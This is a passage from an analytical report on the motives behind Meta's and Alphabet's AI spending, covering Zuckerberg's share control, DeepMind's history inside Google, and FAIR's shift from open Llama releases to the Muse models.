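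A rough calculation suggests that his majority wasn't in immediate danger. At Meta's share price in October 2026, selling $300 billion of ordinary one-vote shares would have reduced his voting power from 60.6% to about 56%. If he had also sold a tenth of his own stake in voting shares, he would still have had about 53%. The new shares protect him if Meta needs much more than $300 billion, or if he wants to sell much more of his stake later.

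He had tried to create non-voting shares before. In June 2016, Facebook's shareholders approved a similar plan. Tharakan, in *Facebook investors OK new share class to keep Zuckerberg at helm*, describes it as a way for him to give away his wealth while keeping control. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Facebook dropped the unpopular plan in 2017. The stated purpose has since changed from philanthropy to mostly AI, so he probably wants control whatever he uses it for. If he cared most about reaching superintelligence, he might have accepted fewer votes in exchange for the money, although he may think Meta would give up the attempt without him.

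A founder's belief in something other than AGI can also drive this kind of spending. Meta's Reality Labs lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025, while Zuckerberg promoted virtual worlds as the future of the internet. Most chief executives would have struggled to keep funding that division for so long.

At Google, Page and Brin control the shareholder vote but don't run the company. Google announced non-voting shares in 2012 and distributed them in 2014 after settling a shareholder lawsuit, well before its largest spending on AI. Hassabis told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that Brin had been programming, that Page was involved in more strategic ways, and that their return had been "fantastic". Lichtenberg, who wrote up the interview, adds that their return has helped secure the resources for training large models. These accounts support the idea that the founders influence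 where the money goes, but Hassabis had little reason to criticise two men who control his employer.

Belief in AI alone does not easily explain the timing. In 2000, Page already wanted Google to build AI, yet Alphabet's capital expenditure was only $32 billion as late as 2023. It rose steeply after ChatGPT showed that people wanted such systems and that a rival could build them. The founders may have been waiting for the technology to become good enough, or competition may have mattered more, with their belief only making it easier to approve very large sums.

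### Imitation among executives

Executives may also be copying each other. In 1990, the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that managers who care about their reputation may follow rivals even when their own information suggests doing something else. They look incompetent if they make a mistake alone, but only unlucky if everyone else makes it too.

Some evidence suggests that the companies are spending to keep up with one another. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft all signalled higher spending on the same day in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year* describes Meta as "determined to catch up with rivals". An executive's audience can also influence the headline figures. At a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028.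 He was then caught on an open microphone telling President Trump, "I wasn't sure which number you wanted to go with." Li later explained that the figure included staff and other operations as well as data centres.

But companies that see the same demand and the same research results will make similar plans without copying each other. Fear for his reputation also doesn't explain Zuckerberg's behaviour well, because nobody can dismiss him and investors have repeatedly sold Meta's shares over its spending. It may better explain the behaviour of Alphabet's hired managers. Apple kept its capital expenditure far below that of Google and Meta, so executives in the industry could refuse to join in.

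If rivals generally cut their spending, a company's response would help outsiders infer its motive. An imitator would cut as well, and a company mainly defending its products could safely do the same. A founder who wanted superintelligence for its own sake might carry on, perhaps buying the chips and hiring the researchers that rivals no longer wanted. Rivals' spending has kept rising so far, so outsiders haven't been able to observe the difference.

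### An investment bubble

In a bubble, people invest because they expect others to keep paying more, and investment grows well beyond what its eventual returns can support. Zuckerberg accepts that AI may be a bubble. In Stripe's 2025 *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that a bubble would be expensive but "not necessarily the end of the world". Meta was then planning to spend $65–70 billion a year, about half its present rate. heise online reports that in September 2025 he again called a bubble possible and said that missing out was the greater risk.

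Some of the industry's plans are hard to connect to any likely income. Deccan Chronicle reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted eventually to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week, at more than $40 billion per gigawatt. That would cost over $2 trillion a year, well above what S&P Global's analyst expects the whole industry to spend on infrastructure in 2027. Google's cloud business depends partly on AI laboratories that need outside investors to cover their costs.

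Investors' enthusiasm can't explain Google and Meta's earlier spending, though, because both companies paid for it out of their own profits. Meta's shares also fell about 8% in October 2025 when Zuckerberg promised to spend more, whereas investors in a bubble usually reward such promises. Investors' enthusiasm has become a more plausible explanation in 2026, now that both companies are spending more than their operations bring in and Alphabet is selling new shares.

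AI chips may be worth running for only about five years. If demand collapsed and took that long to recover, most of the machines Google and Meta are buying now would be obsolete before anyone needed them. The common defence of bubbles, that they leave something useful behind, would then apply less well than it did to optical fibre. Telephone companies laid far too much of it in the late 1990s and several went bankrupt, but later internet companies used the cables for decades.

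## What has Google done with DeepMind?

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the lab had no product or revenue and aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its history since then tests whether such a programme can survive inside an advertising company. For about nine years, Google funded the lab and asked for fairly little in return, but refused to make it legally independent. Since merging it with Google Brain in 2023, Google has relied on it for the Gemini models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge in August 2026, runs both the Gemini app and the research, and still says the aim is AGI.

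### The sale and its conditions

Hassabis has attributed the sale to DeepMind's need for money. According to Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, he thought the company would need about $7 billion to keep up with the largest technology companies, but its funding rounds raised barely $10 million. His researchers earned about $100,000 a year, and bigger companies were offering up to $10 million to hire them away. Those companies had noticed DeepMind because its software had learned to play old Atari video games without being told the rules. Hassabis gave the $7 billion figure years later, so hindsight may have influenced it.

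Facebook offered more money than Google. *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. If so, Hassabis gave up money to get an owner who shared his priorities. Page had been calling AI the ultimate version of Google since 2000.

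Google also made DeepMind two promises. TIME reported in August 2024 that one was never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. The other concerned control of AGI. According to 9to5Google, which cites a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. Neither company said who sat on the board, though all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members.

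According to *1843*, Google agreed to give up control of AGI, the most valuable thing DeepMind could make. But Google gave up nothing immediately in 2014, when most people thought AGI was decades away. The agreement would also take effect only once somebody decided that a system was AGI, and there is no accepted test for that. Neither company has published the contract, and *1843* relied on an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

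The ethics board seems to have met only once, in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to a December 2023 New York Times report. Musk was a member, and a few months after the meeting he helped found OpenAI. The agreement may still be in force on paper, but the board can't control anything if it doesn't meet.

The promise about military use lasted longer. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, who worked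 on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal, and some London staff began trying to form a union.

Google's advertising business doesn't fully explain the Pentagon deal. OpenAI and xAI, which don't belong to an advertising company, signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. An independent DeepMind might have signed or refused. But its founders had asked for a guarantee so that the decision wouldn't depend on whoever was running Google, and that guarantee didn't hold.

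### Who paid for the laboratory

DeepMind Technologies, the British company that Google bought, has to publish accounts. The table gives its turnover and its after-tax profit or loss, in millions of pounds, taken from press reports of those accounts.

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −282 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2023 | 1,530 | 113 |

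DeepMind lost £1.23 billion in the three years to 2019. In 2019 Alphabet also wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. These losses were large for a laboratory but small for Alphabet. DeepMind's 2019 loss was less than 2% of Alphabet's $34.3 billion profit that year.

DeepMind became profitable in 2020, but nearly all its income, before and after, came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and technical work. It could therefore go from a loss to a profit if Alphabet paid more for the same work. Something like this seems to have happened in 2020, when turnover tripled while costs rose by less than a tenth. Alphabet may have begun paying more because tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would.

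The accounts are more useful for showing how much Alphabet was willing to spend. Subtracting the profit from turnover, or adding the loss, gives a rough figure for costs, which rose from about £340 million in 2017 to £1.4 billion in 2023. This probably understates the cost of the merged laboratory, because Google Brain's staff in California didn't work for the British company. By 2024 the British company was little more than a legal shell, since DeepMind stated that other Alphabet companies directly employed its workforce.

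### What Google got in the early years

Much of DeepMind's early work had no use in a Google product. In 2017 its program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to generate the games. Google hadn't yet begun renting TPUs to customers, so it lost no cloud revenue, but its search and translation teams used the same kind of chip.

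DeepMind's best-known work for Google cut the cost of cooling its data centres. Engineers trained neural networks on past sensor readings, such as temperatures, power use and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the engineers could rule out settings that would exceed safe limits. DeepMind announced in July 2016 that the system had reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. From 2018, the system controlled the cooling equipment directly, under human supervision.

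The saving was worth much less than that percentage suggests, because cooling is only part of a data centre's overhead (the electricity that doesn't reach the computers). Total overhead fell by 15%. At the time, Google's data centres used about 0.12 units of overhead for each unit that reached a computer, so a 15% cut in every data centre would have saved 0.018 units out of 1.12, or 1.6% of the electricity. Google used about 5.7 terawatt-hours in 2015. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would have saved about $5.5 million a year, roughly a hundredth of what DeepMind lost in 2018.

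WaveNet, a DeepMind model that generates speech, reached more of Google's users. It began as research and by late 2017 provided the voice of Google's digital assistant. But the known product work doesn't come close to explaining DeepMind's losses of almost half a billion pounds a year. Google was paying mainly for what DeepMind might achieve later, or for the reputation it brought.

One early project did become an ordinary part of Google. DeepMind's health team built Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's kidneys were failing. DeepMind promised never to connect patients' data to Google's products and appointed a panel of outside reviewers to check its work. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the team, and the panel was disbanded. Google said the hospitals would still control the data, but as with the ethics board, the outside oversight lasted only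 while DeepMind could run its own affairs.

### The attempt to become independent

By 2017 DeepMind's founders wanted more protection from Google than the ethics board offered. Mint, drawing on Mallaby's book, describes three years of negotiations, code-named Project Mario, in which Hassabis and Suleyman tried to make DeepMind semi-independent, with a nine-member oversight board. According to The Verge Today's account of Parmy Olson's 2021 Wall Street Journal report, the founders suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit. They argued that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

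A nonprofit has no shareholders who can claim its profits or sell it, so Google would have had to give up ownership of a laboratory it had bought. Google would presumably have kept funding DeepMind, which had no other large source of income, and might have kept a right to use the research in return. Mint reported that Pichai refused to let AI leave the core of Google. He had been telling shareholders since 2016 that the world was moving to "AI first", and he could hardly build every product on technology that another organisation controlled.

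The founders could have left. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that they persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind. But DeepMind cost about £570 million (roughly $750 million) to run in 2018, so the pledge would have covered only about 16 months. A new company would also have needed to buy chips, and Google would have kept the existing patents and code.

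Hassabis may have looked for income outside Google. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a podcast summary, he secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to compete with the mathematician and investor Jim Simons. If the fund had succeeded, DeepMind would have depended less on Google's money. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Google raised the pay of DeepMind's founders and staff, and they stayed.

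DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over and it would remain part of Google. Suleyman had already left the laboratory for a policy job at Google.

Google would have refused whether it wanted DeepMind for its products or wanted to own the first AGI, so the refusal doesn't show which aim mattered more. It did mean that Google would decide what to do if the two aims ever conflicted. Page and Brin had the votes to overrule Pichai, but *Book review* suggests that although they understood the future of AI better than he did, they weren't active enough in the company to offset his concern with the nearer term.

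Independence might not have protected DeepMind's aims for long anyway, because an organisation that needs billions of dollars for chips depends on whoever provides the money, whatever its legal form. OpenAI had a structure much like the one DeepMind's founders wanted, with a nonprofit board in charge. When that board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days.

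### The merger with Google Brain

Before 2023, Google funded two laboratories that trained large language models separately. Brain built PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. Pichai merged the laboratories in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He made Hassabis chief executive of the new Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean its chief scientist.

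Combining the two efforts allowed Google to train a larger model. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of text the model reads. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found in 2022 that $N$ and $D$ should grow in equal proportion. If two teams with the same amount of computing power combine it, $C$ doubles, and both $N$ and $D$ can grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The merged team can train one model with 40% more parameters on 40% more text, where it would otherwise have had two smaller models that did much the same thing.

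Researchers lost some freedom in return. TBPN Digest reports that Hassabis organised them into "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video games industry, and had them work on shared code towards defined goals. For a few years this seemed to work well. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals, and Nolan reports that it led OpenAI to declare its own "code red".

DeepMind took on product work in stages. In April 2024 Pichai gave it responsibility for building models across Google and moved the company's Responsible AI teams there, according to MSPoweruser's *Google announces merging DeepMind and Research teams*. The Gemini app team joined that October. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect, to get models into products faster. In the new post, Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai and moved from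 London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to Albergotti's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (2025).

Product work may also be why DeepMind lost its lead. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were improving their models' ability to write code and act as agents. By August 2026 Google's models were well behind on coding tests, and it had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. This is the closest thing to a known case of product aims getting in the way of a more general capability. The explanation comes from only one engineer, though Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding. Coding was also a commercial opportunity, so Google may have chosen the wrong product.

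### Limits on publication

DeepMind built much of its reputation on published research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that DeepMind had become much stricter about what it published. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers needed more people's approval to publish. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company putting out the transformer papers now. Staff also claimed that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals.

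DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Google had a commercial reason to hold some back. It had encouraged its researchers to share their discoveries, and OpenAI had used one of them, the transformer, to build ChatGPT. But a laboratory racing to build AGI would also have wanted to keep its methods from competitors. The claim about unflattering results would be stronger evidence that Google's aim was products, since such papers could embarrass Google without helping a rival build anything.

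### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the Gemini models, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote that his main focus was to deliver "our ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI".

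Dean left the same day after 27 years at Google. He and three other leading Google engineers and researchers founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Google is an investor and will supply the company's cloud computing. Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company the team might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests. He was promoting a new venture, but he also knew very well what Google would pay for. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of job weren't connected.

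*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. It is hard to tell whether Hassabis was promoted to work on AGI or politely removed. Pichai's message presented the new role as a chance for Hassabis to give AGI his full attention. But NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reported that a Google spokesperson told Reuters he would have few direct reports. He can therefore advise on how Google builds AGI, but he no longer directs the people building it.

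Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called it a "small step" in a trend that had gone on for some time. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and freedom in research. The engineers were anonymous, and morale was poor, so they may have judged the change harshly. But they were right that Kavukcuoglu works in California and reports to Pichai.

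The departures of other well-known researchers are weaker evidence. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June, and Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that David Silver, a longtime DeepMind researcher, left in February. Some may have wanted more freedom. Staff told Nolan that others were frustrated at falling behind, or hoped to get rich by joining a rival before it went public.

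DeepMind's position had improved by late November, after four new Gemini models. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu telling the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". The Arabic version of the interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris), reports that he described reaching AGI first as the laboratory's fixed compass. Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had shifted away from research on the most advanced language models.

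The new management can't take all the credit for the recovery. Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, in April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive.

### Absorbed, or at the centre?

On one reading, Google's product business has absorbed DeepMind. The outside checks lapsed, the bid for independence failed, and one person now answers to Pichai for both the research and the app. Insider.gr's *Google*, summarising an August Financial Times report, describes the aim of the reorganisation as moving from London's culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products.

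On the other reading, general models became the product, so Google no longer had to choose between building products and pursuing AGI. In 2017 a system that learned board games was no use to a search engine, but by 2026 a model that reasoned better could improve search, the Gemini app and Google's cloud service at once. Hassabis boasted to staff that DeepMind had become the "AI engine room of Google". The table shows what is known about the markers of each aim in the two periods.

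| Marker | 2014 to 2022 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers set their own priorities | To a large extent | Less, with shared code and defined goals |
| Research computing goes to work no product needs | Some of it, including thousands of TPUs for games | Unknown |
| The laboratory publishes its main results | Usually | Some papers wait six months |
| The company tolerates losses without product duties | Yes, with a little product work | No, as DeepMind builds Gemini and runs its app |
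| The laboratory hires from remote fields | Yes, including neuroscience and biology | No clear change |
| Products give way when the aims conflict | No known case | No known case, and perhaps one in the other direction |

DeepMind's early years at Google fit an AGI aim better than the later ones, but the loss of the fourth marker, protection from product duties, is weaker evidence of absorption than it looks. The invented figures given earlier for very rich companies put the chance that a laboratory lacks this protection at 0.55 if products are the main aim and 0.3 if AGI is. If we start from even odds, DeepMind's product duties would lower the probability of an AGI aim to about 35%. But once a general model is also the main product, a company pursuing AGI has its own reasons to impose those duties, because users supply money and examples of the model's mistakes. If that raises the 0.3 to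 0.5, the probability falls only to 48%.

The move to California is also ambiguous. It brought DeepMind closer to Pichai and the advertising business, but also to Brin, who had told the Gemini team that the final race to AGI was under way. Morris reports that Kavukcuoglu moved there to be near the leadership, and Brin in particular. Brin controls far more votes than Hassabis ever did, so he may be better able to protect the AGI aim, though with less interest in outside checks on how Google uses AGI.

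The second reading better explains the work on Gemini, and the first better explains what happened to the laboratory's independence. The aims have coincided only where a more general model is also a better product. Research that might lead to AGI but wouldn't improve Gemini for ten years has a weaker case for funding than it had in 2017, especially now that Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. Funding for AlphaFold's successors is more secure because Isomorphic gives them a business of their own.

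How Google divides its chips between products and research would help show which of the two readings is right. Morris reports that Kavukcuoglu, as chief AI architect, also helps settle disputes between Google teams over scarce TPUs. He told the Financial Times that this competition wasn't a zero-sum game because each part of the business strengthens the others. That may be true over several years, but a TPU can't run an experiment while it is serving customers, and Google doesn't publish how it divides TPUs between the two uses.

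## What has Facebook done with its AI research laboratory?

Facebook built its own AI laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, and also tried to buy DeepMind. For about nine years, FAIR published most of its work and chose many of its own problems. Since 2022, Meta has moved it three times, cut its staff and made it part of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The new organisation uses the same models to pursue superintelligence and to run Muse, an assistant that people use most often for shopping.

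### The terms LeCun set

Facebook had avoided research that wasn't tied to a product until Zuckerberg and Schroepfer recruited Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University. Facebook accepted the three conditions LeCun has said he set: he would stay in New York, he would keep his university post, and the laboratory would publish its research and release its code.

At the time, Facebook gave up little by publishing its research openly. It had no reputation in AI research, and many of the best researchers wouldn't work in secret. It also sold no AI, so a rival that learned from its papers couldn't take its customers. LeCun's condition was easier to enforce than the ethics board that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google, because anyone could see whether the lab was still publishing.

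Even so, Facebook had products in mind from the start. In the San Jose Mercury News article *Get smart* (2014), LeCun described plans to recognise faces better in photos and to understand users' posts so that Facebook could show them more relevant messages. Zuckerberg told analysts that AI could answer people's questions by making sense of everything they shared. In March 2014 he invested his own money in Vicarious, a start-up whose software recognised and drew images. He didn't need to make this investment to improve Facebook, so it suggests some personal interest in AI.

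### Research and applied groups

In 2015 Facebook set up a separate group, Applied Machine Learning, to put research to use in its feed, ads and photo tools. FAIR could leave most product work to that group. Its researchers wrote programs that played Go, poker and the negotiating game Diplomacy, though Facebook needed none of these programs. Other projects were close to the business. Kahn reported that in January 2020 Facebook released software that turned speech into text in real time, which could caption live video and help moderators find hate speech in it.

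LeCun stopped managing FAIR in January 2018 and became chief AI scientist. Jerome Pesenti, who had worked at IBM, took charge of both FAIR and the applied AI group. When Pesenti left in June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved the teams to the product divisions that used their work. FAIR went to Reality Labs, the division for headsets and glasses.

That arrangement lasted about a year and a half. In February 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Zuckerberg created a product group for generative AI under Ahmad Al-Dahle. In January 2024, he announced that Meta was pursuing a more ambitious goal, AGI, and moved FAIR's researchers closer to products by putting them in the same part of the company as Al-Dahle's group.

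Meta and Alphabet handled similar protein research differently. In 2022 a FAIR team used a language model trained on protein sequences to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins, most of them from microbes. Alphabet built a company around DeepMind's AlphaFold, but Meta disbanded its team of about a dozen in 2023, during much larger job cuts. The scientists founded a start-up, EvolutionaryScale. In November 2025 they joined Biohub, the research organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund, which suggests that he thought the work was worth funding, though not through Meta.

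### Llama, and why a company might give a model away

Llama began as a FAIR project, with much of the work done in Paris. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed free commercial use, except by the few companies, including Google, that already had more than 700 million monthly users.

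Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on more than 16,000 chips. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations by the formula $C \approx 6ND$. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the final training run would have cost about $62 million, less than 0.2% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2024. Salaries and failed experiments would add a good deal.

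Meta needed such a model for its own assistant anyway, so the real cost of giving it away was the money it could have made by keeping the model closed, plus any help it gave rivals. Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, explains why he thought this was worth it. (Strictly, Llama was open-weight rather than open source, since Meta restricted its use and didn't release the training data.) *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his central commercial claim, that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models.

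A free model can also hurt those companies. Suppose a rival charges $10 per million tokens and spends $3 of that running its model. If several cloud companies start hosting a free model of similar quality, competition between them pushes the price towards $3. The rival loses most of the $7 it was using to pay for its next model. Meta loses no sales, and cheap models may help it, because people can make more posts and ads with them.

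Outside developers can improve an open model too. Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project, through which Facebook had published its server designs since 2011, as a precedent. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger quantities, and, by his account, Facebook saved billions of dollars. Outside developers could also save Meta money by writing software that runs a model more efficiently. If Meta devoted a tenth of its 2024 capital expenditure to running language models, a 2% saving on that spending would be worth about $78 million, more than the estimated cost of training the largest Llama 3.1.

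He also wanted Llama to become a standard. Engineers who learn a company's tools elsewhere are easier for it to hire, and other companies write software that works with those tools, as they had with PyTorch. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's model the way its apps depended on Apple's rules. Meta could have avoided that with a closed model of its own, but he argued that Llama would keep up with closed models only if many companies developed tools for it.

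Meta did make some money from Llama. Documents unsealed in March 2025 in the authors' copyright lawsuit showed that some companies that hosted the models had agreed to give Meta a share of their revenue. A more serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument was that Meta could get most of these benefits without paying to develop a model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model, R1, that was better than Llama at reasoning. R1 would push down OpenAI's prices as well as Llama would, and Meta's engineers could study it.

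### How Meta closed its models and reopened some

Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and some complained that Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a public ranking instead of the model it had released. Meta never released the largest version, Behemoth. That July, The New York Times reported that leaders of the new Superintelligence Labs had discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg published his letter on personal superintelligence, in which he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to release.

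| Date | Model | Who could have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, but the very largest companies needed a separate licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | The same |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | The same, except for the unreleased Behemoth |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
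| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, but larger hosting companies need a separate licence |

Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), and runs on a personal computer. Zuckerberg released it on the same day as Meta's August essay, in which he promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Three weeks later, Meta wouldn't say whether it would open its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

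He kept the promise in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. The model was large and useful but not Meta's best, since Meta had already released Spark 1.3 and, three days earlier, the stronger Muse Wonder.

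Meta says Spark Open can run on two of Apple's M5 Ultra desktop computers, which few households own. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would fill 1,632 gigabytes, but the two machines have only 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them, so the desktop version must store most parameters in about one byte each. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open-weight models at scale can take considerable computing power and expertise, although businesses gain more control over their data.

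### Principle or tactic?

Openness was a principle for LeCun, who asked for it before Facebook had anything to gain from Llama. Zuckerberg also makes a moral case for it, writing in the August essay that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But Meta can avoid keeping its models to itself by offering Wonder as a service, without releasing the weights. Wide access seems to be the part of his position that has lasted, and a company that wants billions of users would favour it anyway.

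His commercial argument of 2024 depended on Meta not selling access to its models, but by 2026 Meta was selling it. *Meta dévoile deux nouveaux modèles IA de pointe* gives Wonder's starting price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Selling access can reverse the decision to release a model even if Meta's beliefs stay the same. In an invented example, releasing a model brings Meta outside improvements and other benefits worth 100 a year. If Meta could earn only 20 by keeping the model closed, it should release it. If it sells 400 of access a year and would lose half of that to free copies, it should keep the model closed. An older model that brings in much less may still be worth releasing.

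Concern about safety could explain some of the same behaviour, since a company worried about misuse would also hold back its strongest model and release weaker ones. Meta gave Spark Open additional safety training because it can't recall the weights. But safety doesn't explain the new licence. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model. DeepSeek has no such limit. Meta's clause doesn't stop criminals who download the weights, but it does prevent cloud companies above the threshold from competing with Meta's own service without its agreement. The new threshold covers many ordinary hosting companies, whereas the old one of 700 million users affected only a few very large companies.

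Avoiding regulation doesn't explain the large releases well either. European law gives open-source models some exemptions, but Constantin points out that these don't cover frontier models.

Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open models, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*) that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. The timing and the licence make openness look mainly like a tactic for Zuckerberg, though he seems glad to defend it on principle when it suits the business.

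### The rebuilding of 2025

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's chief AI officer. That was about 22 times what Google had reportedly paid for the whole of DeepMind, although Meta also got nearly half of an established business. Scale's business soon suffered because customers that competed with Meta, including Google, didn't want a supplier partly owned by Meta.

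Wang had built a company but hadn't made his name as a researcher, so Meta hired researchers to work with him. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch refused at first but joined in October 2025. By September 2026 he had decided to leave, and *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until the Muse launch. Meta was still recruiting, and *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz had joined in August, a few months after returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines.

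Some researchers left FAIR even though they were free to publish there. Business Insider found that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta by May 2025, and that several had gone to Mistral, a French rival.

In August 2025 Meta divided the Superintelligence Labs into four groups. TBD Lab, a small group under Wang, would train the largest models. FAIR was to supply it with ideas, and the other two would build products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups, but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. That may be true of one large training run, but FAIR's researchers had worked on many unrelated problems and didn't all have to agree.

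### LeCun's departure

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company. He said he wanted to develop systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Many of the uses he foresaw had nothing to do with Meta's business, so he thought an independent company could spread the technology more widely. Meta planned to partner with the company.

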